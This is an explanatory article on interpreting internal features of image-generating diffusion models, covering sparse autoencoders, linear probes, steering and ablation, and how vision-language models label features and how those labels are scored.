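# Testing what internal features of image generators mean: labels, probes and causal interventions

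## Image generators, their internal features and what a claim about a feature asserts

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image is left. Each layer of the network computes long vectors of numbers, and researchers have begun to attach meanings to particular directions in these vectors. They say, for example, that one direction encodes "tiger texture" and another "depth". This work is part of interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms that a person can check. Someone who knows which direction carries a concept may also be able to edit or remove that concept from inside the network.

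A sentence such as "this direction encodes tiger texture" combines several claims, and testing one may reveal little about the others. Separating them requires some knowledge of how image generators work and of sparse autoencoders and linear probes, two tools researchers use to find these directions.

### Denoising

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out a training recipe that many later generators follow or modify. Take a clean image x_0 and an array e of the same size, filled with random numbers from a normal distribution, and mix the two:

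x_t = √(a_t) · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

As the step t rises, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_t goes from almost clean to almost pure noise. The squares of the two weights add to 1, which keeps the spread of the values about constant. Ho and colleagues write a_t with a bar over it because it is a running product of factors slightly below 1. Multiplying the factors in their 1,000-step schedule gives an a_t of about 0.08 at step 500, where the image has a weight of 0.28 and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At step 1,000, the image's weight is below 0.01.

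During training, the network receives x_t and t and predicts e, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise. Generation starts at the highest t with pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats at lower values of t. "Early" denoising steps are therefore the noisiest ones, with the largest t. Solving the equation above for x_0, with the predicted noise in place of e, gives an estimate of the finished picture at any step. The network uses the same weights at every step and only its input changes, so a researcher who finds a direction at one step can look for it at all the others.

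Two newer generators, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, use a simpler mixture called rectified flow, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · e, with t between 0 and 1 (*ConceptAttention*, 2025). Image and noise have equal weight at t = 0.5. "Halfway through" can therefore mean different amounts of noise in different models, which matters when comparing experiments on timing.

In nearly all large generators, x_0 is a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and restores it. They then ran the whole denoising process on the compressed version. A typical setting reduces a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, arranged as a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell. The compressed image,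 while still partly noisy, is called the noisy latent. Once the noise is gone, a decoder turns it into pixels.

### Prompts and guidance

A separate text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, these vectors influence the image through cross-attention. For each position in the image grid, the network computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every piece of the prompt. It turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, uses them to compute a weighted sum of the prompt's value vectors, and passes the result to that position. This lets the part of the grid where the tiger is taking shape draw on "tiger" while the background draws on "jungle".

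Most multi-step generators also exaggerate the prompt's influence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with the condition and, in a random share of cases, without it. At each denoising step they then ran it twice and combined the two noise predictions. In the notation of Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, the combination is

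e_guided = e_unprompted + s · (e_prompted − e_unprompted)

With s = 1 this is just the prompted prediction. With s = 5, a value of 0.4 in the unprompted pass and 0.6 in the prompted one becomes 0.4 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.4. (Ho and Salimans write the weight as w, where s = 1 + w.)

Guidance complicates any experiment that changes the network's internals, because the change can be made in either pass or in both. Suppose that adding a direction in either pass shifts that pass's noise prediction by d. Adding it in both passes leaves the difference between them unchanged and moves the guided prediction by d. Adding it only in the prompted pass moves the guided prediction by s · d, or 5d in the example. Adding it in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the unprompted pass moves the guided prediction by (2s − 1) · d, or 9d. Real networks are not that linear, but a stated steering strength is hard to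 interpret without knowing which pass received it.

### U-Nets, transformers and few-step generators

The older denoising network is the U-Net, which Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL use. It shrinks the image grid in stages along a downward path to a narrow middle, then enlarges it again along an upward path. Text enters at several of these stages. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) reports that in SDXL's U-Net, eleven groups of layers, called transformer blocks, take in the prompt by cross-attention. Names such as down.2.1, mid.0 and up.0.1 show whether a block is on the downward path, in the middle or on the upward path. The blocks that Surkov and colleagues study work on a grid of 16 × 16 positions. In a 512 × 512 pixel image, each position covers a square 32 pixels wide, so these blocks give only coarse information about location.

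Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the noisy latent into small patches and treats them as a sequence of tokens, so a 32 × 32 grid cut into 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens. The number of tokens stays the same from the first layer to the last, so there is no narrow middle in which to look for compressed meaning. Their model took class labels instead of sentences. According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), the later PixArt model added cross-attention to text. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), processes text and image tokens side by side and passes information between them in both directions, so the representation of the prompt also changes from layer to layer. FLUX.1 is a model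 of the same type. The overview *Generative Models* (2026) counts diffusion transformers and their variants as a dominant family of modern generators.

Few-step generators cut the number of denoising steps from dozens to between one and four. SDXL Turbo was made from SDXL using the method in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023). A student network starts as a copy of the slow model and learns from both the output of the slow model, which serves as a frozen teacher, and the output of a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. FLUX.1 also has fast and slow versions. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that Schnell can produce a picture in one step, while Dev needs 20 or more. Few-step models attract interpretability researchers because there is much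 less to inspect. SDXL Turbo in its default setting also omits guidance, which leaves only one pass of the network to study. In that pass, the network's only inputs are the prompt and pure noise, and it must settle composition and fine texture together, whereas a slow model can spread them over many steps.

### Sparse autoencoders

An activation is the vector that a layer produces at one image position and one denoising step. In the SDXL Turbo blocks just mentioned, it has 1,280 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning; it may rise for fur, brickwork and a certain shade of orange. One explanation is that a network can represent more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept its own direction rather than its own entry. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so some concepts interfere with each other, but this is tolerable as long as few concepts are present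 at once.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover such directions. It rebuilds each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes a vector s with one coefficient per dictionary entry, and a decoder turns s back into an approximation h′:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (h − b_pre) + b_act))

h′ = W_dec s + b_pre

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_pre and b_act to reduce the squared distance between h and h′. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, while ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a feature, and its column in W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector the feature adds to the activation when active. Surkov and colleagues used 5,120 features for their 1,280-entry activations, with k between 10 and 160. Shabalin and colleagues used about 64,000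 features and a k of 64 for one of their FLUX.1 analyses.

This toy example of the arithmetic uses three-entry activations and four features. The biases are zero, k is 2, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and h = (2, 1.88, 2.34).

| Feature | Decoder direction | Score on h |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.00 |
| C | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.10 |
| D | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.67 |

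Each score is the sum of the products of matching entries. For B, it is 0.6 × 1.88 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 3.00. TopK keeps A and B. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4). The error, h minus this output, is (0, 0.08, −0.06). Explained variance measures how small such errors are relative to the total variation across a set of activations.

An experimenter steers with B by adding a multiple of its direction to h, and ablates B by subtracting 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8). Adding three more units of B raises its score to 6 and leaves A's at 2. D's direction overlaps with B's, so D's score also rises, from 0.67 to 2.59, and passes A's. If the encoder were run again, B and D would be active and A would have a coefficient of zero, even though the part of the activation that A describes hasn't changed. With thousands of overlapping directions instead of four, a coefficient of zero can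 mean that the concept is missing or only that k other features scored higher.

The SAE applies the same encoder at every image position, so each feature has a coefficient at each position. Arranged on the grid, these coefficients form the feature's activation map. In Surkov and colleagues' setting, a single block at a single step has 5,120 maps of 16 × 16 cells. Most cells are zero, because with k = 10 at most one coefficient in 512 is nonzero. Researchers usually begin interpreting a feature by enlarging its map to the size of the picture and overlaying it as a heat map.

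The SAE is trained only on activations, without labels for concepts such as tigers. Some of the features it learns may be useless, such as dead features, which never activate. A person or another model adds a label like "tiger texture" afterwards, as a hypothesis.

### Linear probes

A linear probe starts instead with a property the researcher chooses in advance, such as the depth of the scene at each position. The researcher collects activations for which the right answer is known and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts the property. For a yes-or-no property, a threshold turns the number into an answer. If the predictions hold up on new images, a linear predictor can recover the property from the activations. The probe has to be linear because a more flexible one might compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Even a linear probe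 can learn a good deal on its own when it has over a thousand weights, so researchers also train it on control tasks with arbitrary labels.

The weight vector w is a direction in the same space as an SAE's decoder directions, and an experimenter can add or remove it in the same way, but it need not match any feature.

### What "this feature encodes tiger texture" asserts

Researchers had to separate correlation from cause in image generators well before anyone trained an SAE on a diffusion model. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of generator that makes an image in one pass, and by their own account gave the first systematic analysis of what such networks represent internally. They worked with units, which are single channels of a layer, each with its own map. They first compared every unit's map with the region that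 a separate segmentation model marked as, say, "table", and scored the match as the area of overlap divided by the combined area. One unit of a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of quite different shapes and colours. They then switched units off by forcing them to zero, or on by forcing them to a constant, and measured how much of the object appeared in the resulting picture. They defined the causal effect as the average difference between "on" and "off". Objects tended to depend on several units at once, so they searched for sets of units. Forcing a set of tree units to zero removed trees from pictures of churches and left the buildings in place.

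Bau and colleagues gave two reasons for testing whether units cause objects to appear. First, a unit may match an object closely without causing it. Second, finding information about an object in a layer is uninteresting in their setting, because the layer's full output determines the image and so must contain information about every visible object. The second reason is weaker for diffusion models. At an early step, most of the denoising is still to come and no single layer's output determines the image, so it is worth testing whether an activation already carries information about the scene's depth.

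In the language of SAEs, "this feature encodes tiger texture" can assert any of four things.

| Reading | What it asserts | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The feature is active where tiger texture appears, and hardly anywhere else | Activation maps and labels, checked on images that played no part in choosing the label |
| Readability | A simple predictor can recover tiger texture from the activations | Linear probes with control tasks |
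| Production | Adding the feature's decoder direction puts tiger texture into the picture | Steering |
| Reliance | The network uses this feature when it makes tiger texture unaided | Ablation, on prompts that would otherwise yield tiger texture |

A feature is specific to a concept if it is active only where the concept is present, and sensitive to it if it is active wherever the concept is present. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 image positions show tiger fur and that the feature is active at 50 positions, 45 of them on fur. Then 90% of the positions where it is active show fur, but it detects only 45% of the fur positions. Labels based on the images that activate a feature most strongly tend to hide low sensitivity, because those images don't include the cases it misses. (In medical statistics, "specificity" instead means the share of fur-free positions where the feature is inactive. Here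 that is 895 out of 900, but any rarely active feature would score about as high.) The wording of the label also matters. "Tiger texture", "tiger" and "orange and black stripes" imply different responses to a tiger-print sofa or an outline drawing of a tiger, so a test must include such cases to distinguish the three labels.

Unlike the other claims, a claim of readability concerns the whole activation and need not involve the feature. A probe may succeed along a direction that no feature matches. Inferring readability from a feature is safer, because the encoder computes the feature's coefficient from the activation by little more than a weighted sum. If the feature reliably tracks tiger texture, a probe for that texture will probably succeed too.

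A feature has a causal effect, in the usual sense, if changing it changes the image as its label predicts. This covers both production and reliance, so it is easy to establish one and claim the other. Response implies neither. A feature may track stripes that other parts of the network have drawn, without any later layer using it, or it may track the tall grass in which the training images tend to show tigers. Production can also hold without reliance. A strong push along a direction may move the activations to values that never occur in ordinary generation, and stripes that appear then are poor evidence about how the network normally makes stripes. Ablation addresses this problem, but its results also need careful interpretation. Stripes may survive because other features carry the same information, or vanish because the removal damaged the whole picture. Of the four readings, reliance is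 the closest to what people seem to mean when they say that a network represents something, and it can fail even when the other three hold.

### Scoring the pictures

To test claims about production or reliance, researchers must judge whether tiger texture appeared or disappeared and whether the rest of the scene stayed the same. With thousands of images, they leave much of this judging to two automatic scores.

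CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. It is at most 1 and can compare an image with a text or with another image. SigLIP is a later model of the same kind with a different training objective. Scores between images and texts usually stay far below 1 even for good matches, so a score can be interpreted only against a baseline, such as the same text's score with unrelated images. CLIP similarity also gives a single number for the whole picture, so it does not show where a pattern such as stripes appears.

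LPIPS measures how different two images look. It runs both through a network trained on image recognition, takes the differences between their activations at several layers, and averages them with weights that researchers fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference. LPIPS does not measure whether a change was the intended one.

The two scores complement each other in a steering test. An intervention that replaces a portrait of a pirate with a photograph of a tiger has a high CLIP similarity to "tiger texture" but also a large LPIPS distance from the original. An intervention that does nothing has an LPIPS distance of 0. Surkov and colleagues therefore plot one score against the other and count an intervention as better when it gains more CLIP similarity for the same LPIPS distance. Tests of response also use CLIP similarity,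 to compare a label with the images that activate the feature most. Because the network made those images without any intervention, a high score is no evidence that adding the feature would change an image.

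## Labelling features with vision-language models and scoring the labels

Surkov and colleagues labelled one feature "tiger texture" themselves. Researchers can label a few features this way by looking at pictures, but it is hardly practical for the thousands in each of that team's dictionaries or the tens of thousands in the FLUX dictionary of Shabalin and colleagues. Both teams therefore used a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. The model receives pictures that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. The resulting label is a claim about what the feature responds to and does not establish whether the feature produces that content in generated images.

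Automatic labelling predates diffusion models. Bau and colleagues compared the units of their generators with the output of a segmentation model, so they could only label units with the categories that model knew. MILAN removed this limit in 2022 by using a captioning network, trained on human annotations, to describe units in free text, according to Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*. General vision-language models have since made the special training unnecessary. The evidence used to produce the labels has changed less. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, object that MILAN and its successors depend almost entirely on the images that activate a unit most. Many of the possible errors in a label result from this dependence.

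### From activating images to a label or a match

Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo for one step on 50,000 random captions and recorded each feature's average coefficient over the image grid. For each feature of the block down.2.1, they then sent GPT-4o three groups of pictures: five in which the feature was inactive, a row in which its activation rose from weak to strong, and the five with the highest activation. (One appendix says the row had four pictures; the next says nine, with activation rising from 10% to 90% of the maximum.) They also sent copies of the activating pictures with the inactive regions covered in white. Without these, GPT-4o could hardly tell a feature for cushions from a feature for living rooms. They asked GPT-4o for up to 400 words of reasoning about what the activating pictures share and the inactive ones lack, and then for a phrase of at most 15 words that fits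 most of the activating pictures.

The published sample labels include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", "Yarn and Knitting Textiles", "Concept of containment or organized enclosure" and "Handling or manipulating various objects". The first two would be easy to refute with a counterexample, but it's much harder to say what would count as evidence against the last two.

Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as both the explainer, which describes FLUX features, and the judge, which scores the descriptions. The explainer receives the images that activate a feature most, with the active regions painted blue. It first describes the blue region in each image and then states the common pattern. The judge receives the explainer's description and one image at a time, marked the same way, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how accurate the description is. The prompt instructs the judge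 to require a literal and specific pattern and to give vague descriptions low scores.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent each feature with an average of image vectors instead of a written label. They work with two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and start from 10,000 generated images. In each image they find the position where a feature is most active and cut out a square around it, 128 pixels wide in a 1,024 × 1,024 SANA-Sprint image. They keep the 64 squares with the highest activations, convert each to a vector with SigLIP 2's image encoder, and average the vectors, weighted by activation. They call this average a visual centroid, and they drop any feature that is active in fewer than 64 images. A user types a description, SigLIP 2's text encoder converts it to a vector, and the method returns the feature whose centroid has the highest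 cosine similarity to that vector.

A query such as "red dress" names an object as well as a colour, and the object can dominate the match. Xu and colleagues therefore also use contrastive queries, in which they subtract the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and rescale the result to length 1. In an invented example with two-entry vectors, the first entry represents dresses and the second redness. If "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" is (1, 0), the difference is (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) after rescaling, which gives redness the larger weight.

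| Feature | Centroid | Match with "red dress" | Match with the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses of any colour | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Red things of any kind | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The direct query returns the dress feature, which would be of little use for turning a blue dress red, while the contrastive query returns the feature for red things.

Without a written label, a feature with a hard-to-name pattern doesn't have to be reduced to a phrase of 15 words, and anyone can look at the 64 squares behind a match. But if half of a feature's squares show zebras and the other half show piano keys, the centroid lies somewhere between the two and may match "black and white stripes" better than "zebra" or "piano keys". The search also always returns a best match, even when the dictionary contains nothing suitable. Xu and colleagues judge the matches by how well the chosen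 features steer, so their results don't show how often a match describes the feature correctly.

The methods also differ in what they count as a strongly activating image, which can change the label. Surkov and colleagues rank images by the feature's average coefficient over all 256 grid positions, while Xu and colleagues rank them by its peak. If a feature has a coefficient of 2 at half of the positions in one image, 20 at four positions in another, and zero elsewhere, the first image has the higher average (1 against 0.31) but the second has the higher peak. Ranking by average therefore favours images that the pattern fills, such as close-ups of knitwear, while ranking by peak favours small, intense responses.

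### How similar the activating images are

One score, which doesn't require a label, measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble each other. They should be similar if the feature is specific to some concept. Surkov and colleagues drew 10 images at random from the top 5% of those that activate a feature and averaged the CLIP similarity of every pair. They did the same for the neurons (individual units) in each block's layers.

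| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images score 0.57, and images made from the same prompt score 0.89. The features of down.2.1 score about 59% of the way from the first figure to the second, and its neurons score 25% of the way. The team also tried principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The first 50 score 0.66, but the average across all of them is 0.58, barely above random images. So an arbitrary direction in this block does not automatically correspond to a coherent set of images, and the SAE finds something that simpler methods miss. In mid.0, the SAE features' advantage over neurons shrinks to 0.03.

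Individual features vary considerably around these averages. The standard deviation in down.2.1 is 0.10, so a feature one standard deviation below the mean scores 0.66, about the same as the average neuron.

The raw scores mean little without a baseline. Xu and colleagues compute a similar score on their cut-out squares with both SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text. For one SANA-Sprint dictionary, the same squares score 0.75 with SigLIP 2 and 0.24 with DINOv3. Their tables give no value for random squares, so readers can't tell from either score how coherent the features are.

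Surkov and colleagues' specificity score is only a rough proxy for whether a feature is active solely where its concept is present. For a feature that is active in 3,000 images, the 2,850 outside the top 5% have no influence on the score. The pairwise comparison also covers whole images, so ten photographs of kitchens would score high whether the feature responds to kitchens, taps or reflections on steel.

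GPT-4o's captions also suggest that coherent images don't guarantee a usable label. Surkov and colleagues found the captions good enough only for down.2.1. They found them unsatisfactory for the other blocks, whose effects on the picture are subtler, although up.0.0 and up.0.1 score almost as high on similarity. They could describe some of these blocks' features by looking at the pictures and heat maps themselves. They list one in up.0.0 for the lower jaws of animals and another for buttons on suits, and in mid.0 they found features for the bottom right part of faces and for the left border of the main object. These patterns depend on a position within an object, which a description of what the pictures have in common could easily miss. The scored labels therefore all come from down.2.1, the block where labelling worked best.

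### How well a label fits, and how often the feature responds to it

Surkov and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between each down.2.1 label and the images in the feature's top 5%. The average was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the label text, which served as an upper reference point. The labels' average is therefore (0.21 − 0.12) / (0.25 − 0.12), or about 69%, of the way from the random-image score to the generated-image score. Because the published values have only two decimals, the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 77%.

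This result suggests that the labels are roughly right, but it probably doesn't show that their wording is precise, because random images are a very easy comparison. For a tiger-texture feature, the label "tiger" would probably do about as well as "tiger texture" against images of kitchens and football stadiums. The scored images may also include some that GPT-4o used to write the label, since it worked from the feature's most activating images.

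To measure sensitivity, Surkov and colleagues worked from label to feature. For each label, they used a sentence-similarity model to find the 100 captions closest in meaning among 1.5 million. They generated an image from each caption and calculated the share of images in which the labelled feature was active over more than a given fraction of the area.

| Area on which the feature is active | Captions close to the label | Random baseline |
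|---|---|---|
| More than 0% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| More than 10% | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| More than 30% | 0.27 | 0.001 |

On the 16 × 16 grid, the first row requires at least one active position, the second at least 26 and the third at least 77. A pair of sneakers in a street scene may fill less than a tenth of the picture, so a low share in the second or third row doesn't necessarily mean that the feature missed them. Small objects are less likely to explain the first row, where a feature is, on average, completely inactive in 40% of the images whose captions are closest to its label.

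Such a failure may occur because the label is wrong or imprecise, or because SDXL Turbo did not draw what the caption described. Surkov and colleagues mention both possibilities. The caption may also resemble the label without being about the same thing. The feature itself is insensitive only if none of these explanations applies. The standard deviations of 0.30 to 0.34 suggest that some features respond to nearly every matching caption and others to very few. A person could find out whether the second group has worse labels or worse features by checking, in a sample of the failures, whether the object is in the picture.

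Even with such a low random baseline, a feature can be active in many images that don't show its concept. Suppose that one image in 1,000 shows sneakers, and that a sneaker feature behaves exactly like the averages in the table. Among 10,000 random images, 10 show sneakers, and the feature is active in 6 of these. It is active somewhere in about 600 of the 10,000, so only 1% of the images that activate it show sneakers. With the 10% threshold, it is active in 4 of the sneaker images and in 30 images altogether, which raises the share to 13%. Real features may differ from these averages, and the result depends heavily on how rare the concept is. But the example shows that a feature can have a coherent top 5%, a well-fitting label and a low random baseline while most of its activity is unrelated to the label. Measuring specificity properly would require sampling images from the whole range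 of activations, including the weak ones, and checking each for the concept.

### Judging labels on FLUX

The judge used by Shabalin and colleagues comes from work on language models. In a method from 2023, one language model explained a neuron and then predicted from the explanation how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of new text. Detection scoring replaced this prediction with a task that takes less compute. The judge receives a description and a mix of examples, only some of which activate the feature. It decides which examples match the description, and a good description lets it separate the two groups.

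Shabalin and colleagues used their version to compare SAE features, ITDA entries and individual neurons at layer 18 of FLUX. ITDA (Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations) builds a dictionary from recorded activations, adding an activation as a new entry whenever the current dictionary reconstructs it badly. A search procedure, rather than a trained encoder, then finds the few entries that best reconstruct each new activation. SAE features and ITDA entries received comparable scores. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few scored extremely high. The team published the scores as histograms without averages, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

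Inspecting the images revealed a difference that the scores had missed. SAE features tended to capture concrete objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA entries typically captured colours, textures and regions of the picture. Both can score highly, because a label such as "blue area" may be entirely accurate. But the SAE would probably be more useful to someone who wants a feature that adds a hat. Any score that measures only whether a label is true of the images has this limitation, because it doesn't measure how much the label explains.

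The choice of test images is a larger problem. Shabalin and colleagues describe using only the images that activate a feature most, with the active regions marked. With these images, the judge can reject "hat" as a label for a picture of a shoe, but it can't detect low sensitivity, and it can penalize an overly broad label only because it is instructed to mark down vague descriptions. Using the same model as explainer and judge may also matter, because Gemini may miss a pattern when writing the description and miss it again when checking it.

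An invented example shows how much a label's score depends on the comparison images. Suppose a feature responds to tiger stripes on any surface, and its ten top images are all photographs of tigers. The first of three possible tests uses only these ten images. The second adds ten random pictures of kitchens and cars. The third instead adds ten near misses that leave the feature inactive: four leopards, three outline drawings of tigers and three scarves with plain orange and black bands. The table gives the share of images that each label sorts correctly.

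| Label | Top images only | With random images | With near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger texture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tiger | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Orange and black stripes | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Animal | 100% | 100% | 65% |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on both of the easier tests. Surkov and colleagues chose the five inactive images in GPT-4o's prompt only because they were inactive, so these images have the same weakness as the random pictures here. They may rule out labels such as "photograph" but will seldom help to choose between "tiger" and "tiger texture".

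### Colour and random networks

Shabalin and colleagues warn that their procedure may be picking up simple properties of the images, such as colour, and leave the question to later work. A vision-language model may wrongly label a feature "ripe strawberries" when it responds to anything red. Even if the model correctly labels it "red areas", the feature may just reflect the colours in the pictures and reveal little about what the network has learned.

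Surkov and colleagues have some evidence on the first error from a test they ran for another purpose. They suspected that up.0.1 deals with colour and texture, so they tested whether its features respond to regions of uniform colour. For each feature they took 10 strongly activating images, computed the average colour of the active regions, and measured how far the pixels there differ from it, summing the differences in red, green and blue. The average distance was 73.8 for up.0.1, 86.2 for down.2.1 and 90.7 for images from random prompts, out of a possible 765. Colour therefore seems to matter in up.0.1, but it is unlikely to explain most of the labels in down.2.1, whose features are active on regions almost as varied in colour as random images. Individual features in that block could still be exceptions, and there is no comparable measurement for the FLUX labels alongside the judge's scores.

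The second error calls for a different control. Shabalin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of language models by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. As its title indicates, sparse autoencoders can yield features that look interpretable even when the network has random weights and has learned nothing. Such features can get high label scores because text has a structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. Similar words tend to produce similar activations, which a sparse autoencoder can group. The label then correctly describes a pattern that comes from the input rather than from training.

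Neither Surkov and colleagues nor Shabalin and colleagues report a random-network baseline for their label scores. Surkov and colleagues found that SAE features are more coherent than principal components and neurons from the same trained network, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the coherence would remain if the weights were random.

This control would need adapting for an image generator, because a generator with random weights produces no recognisable pictures to label. With a multi-step model, one could add noise to finished images, feed them to a randomised copy of the network, and label its features with the original images. Some of those features could well respond to blue areas or fine stripes, because a random layer can preserve differences between patches of its input. In a one-step model, the input is pure noise plus the prompt, so the features can't pick up colour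 and texture from an image. But a randomised network still receives vectors from a trained text encoder, and its activations would differ between prompts such as "luxury kitchen" and "football stadium" because those vectors differ. One would run the randomised copy on a set of prompts and label its features with the pictures that the trained model makes from the same prompts. If the text encoder accounted for much of the fit of the down.2.1 labels, the randomised features should approach the real features' score of 0.21. The masked images might help identify features that only track the prompt, since such features wouldn't be expected to be active on the kitchen and inactive on the person standing in it.

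### Near misses in the labelling prompt

Bouanani and colleagues address the problem of misleading top images. In their example, a unit responds to cartons, but if many of its top images show cats sitting in cartons, a vision-language model may well label it "cat". Older methods labelled another unit "spider" and "garden spider" because nearly all of its top images contain a spider. Its fifth-strongest image shows a web without a spider, and the label "spider web" activated the unit much more.

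Their remedy is to pair each top image with a near miss, which is the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those in a large collection that activate the unit less than average. They then give the vision-language model two grids of nine pictures and ask what is present in the first and absent from the second. In one case, the activating images showed women in various settings and the near misses showed mostly men, and the labels changed from describing human activities to describing women.

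They tested this on 200 SAE features of a CLIP image encoder, with three labels for each. Labels from paired images were less repetitive, with 529 different phrases among the 600, compared with 390 for labels from top images alone. They also measured the correlation between each feature's activation on new images and the SigLIP similarity of those images to its label. Using pairs raised this correlation for all but one of the vision-language models they tried, by more than 18% in the best case. The labels' average similarity to activating images rose by only 1.0%, which suggests that whole-image similarity is not very sensitive to better wording.

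Their second method puts the near misses into the averaging step. It extends SemanticLens, which represents a unit by the average CLIP vector of its top images, much as D-Scope does with its squares. Let p be the vector of an activating image and n that of its near miss, both of length 1. The method replaces p by

p − γ · (p · n) · n

where p · n is the cosine similarity of the two and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this removes everything in p that points in the direction of n. If both pictures show a cat and only one shows a carton, the part that remains should mostly concern the carton.

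To compare the labels, the team generated images of each one with a diffusion model, fed them to the network under study, and expressed the unit's average activation as a percentage of its maximum on real images. With the same fixed vocabulary, labels chosen with SemanticLens scored 50% on one set of SAE features, and labels chosen with the new method scored 57%. On average across all methods and networks, adding labels written from top images to the vocabulary raised the score by 8.0%, and adding labels written from paired images raised it by 10.3%. Most of this gain therefore came from having a vision-language model write labels, and the near misses added a smaller amount.

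The subtraction can also remove too much. A feature for elephants had near misses showing other animals from the same habitat, so the method removed whatever elephants share with other animals and chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5 it chose "african elephant". The problem gets worse as the activating images and near misses become more alike. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, their average cosine similarity was 0.96. At that similarity, γ = 1 removes most of the original description, leaving a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28, compared with 0.56 for γ = 0.5. The full subtraction did worse than plain SemanticLens on the original list of diagnoses. A useful near miss has to lack the feature's concept but share most other things, and selecting images for high CLIP similarity and low activation does not guarantee this.

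All of these tests concern image classifiers and encoders, which take a finished picture as input, but the method should be easy to apply to generators. Surkov and colleagues already had the activations of every feature for 50,000 generated images. They could have replaced the five inactive images in each prompt with the closest inactive neighbours of the top five and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

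### Testing guesses and labelling effects

Pairing still takes its candidates from a fixed collection of images, whereas LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, generates new images to test each guess. It starts with a scoreboard of ten categories, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Given the scoreboard, a language model proposes another concept, SDXL generates five images of it, and the network under study processes them. LINE then adds the concept to the scoreboard, with the unit's average activation as its score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more general concept based on the top three. For one unit, the search began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". The final general concept, "table-based exercise", activated the unit less.

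On average, about a quarter of the winning labels came from the language model rather than the initial list. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a standard test to measure how well a unit's activation separates pictures of its label from unrelated pictures, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LINE averaged 0.95, and the three older methods scored between 0.76 and 0.84.

That margin should be discounted somewhat, as the LINE paper acknowledges, because the test uses pictures from SDXL, the same generator LINE uses to optimise its labels. When LINE used pictures from FLUX instead, its scores fell but stayed above those of the older methods. The paper also notes that the measure fails some of the sanity checks that other researchers have proposed for scores of this kind. On a separate test with real images, LINE again ranked first overall. Because its search moves towards whatever activates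 the unit most, LINE may explore only one of two unrelated things that a unit responds to.

The same team also made near misses by using an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph and leave the rest in place. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the units with those labels almost to zero. An edited photograph is a far more demanding comparison than a random picture if the edit works. Sometimes the object remained or the editing left artefacts, and then a failed test did not show that the label was wrong.

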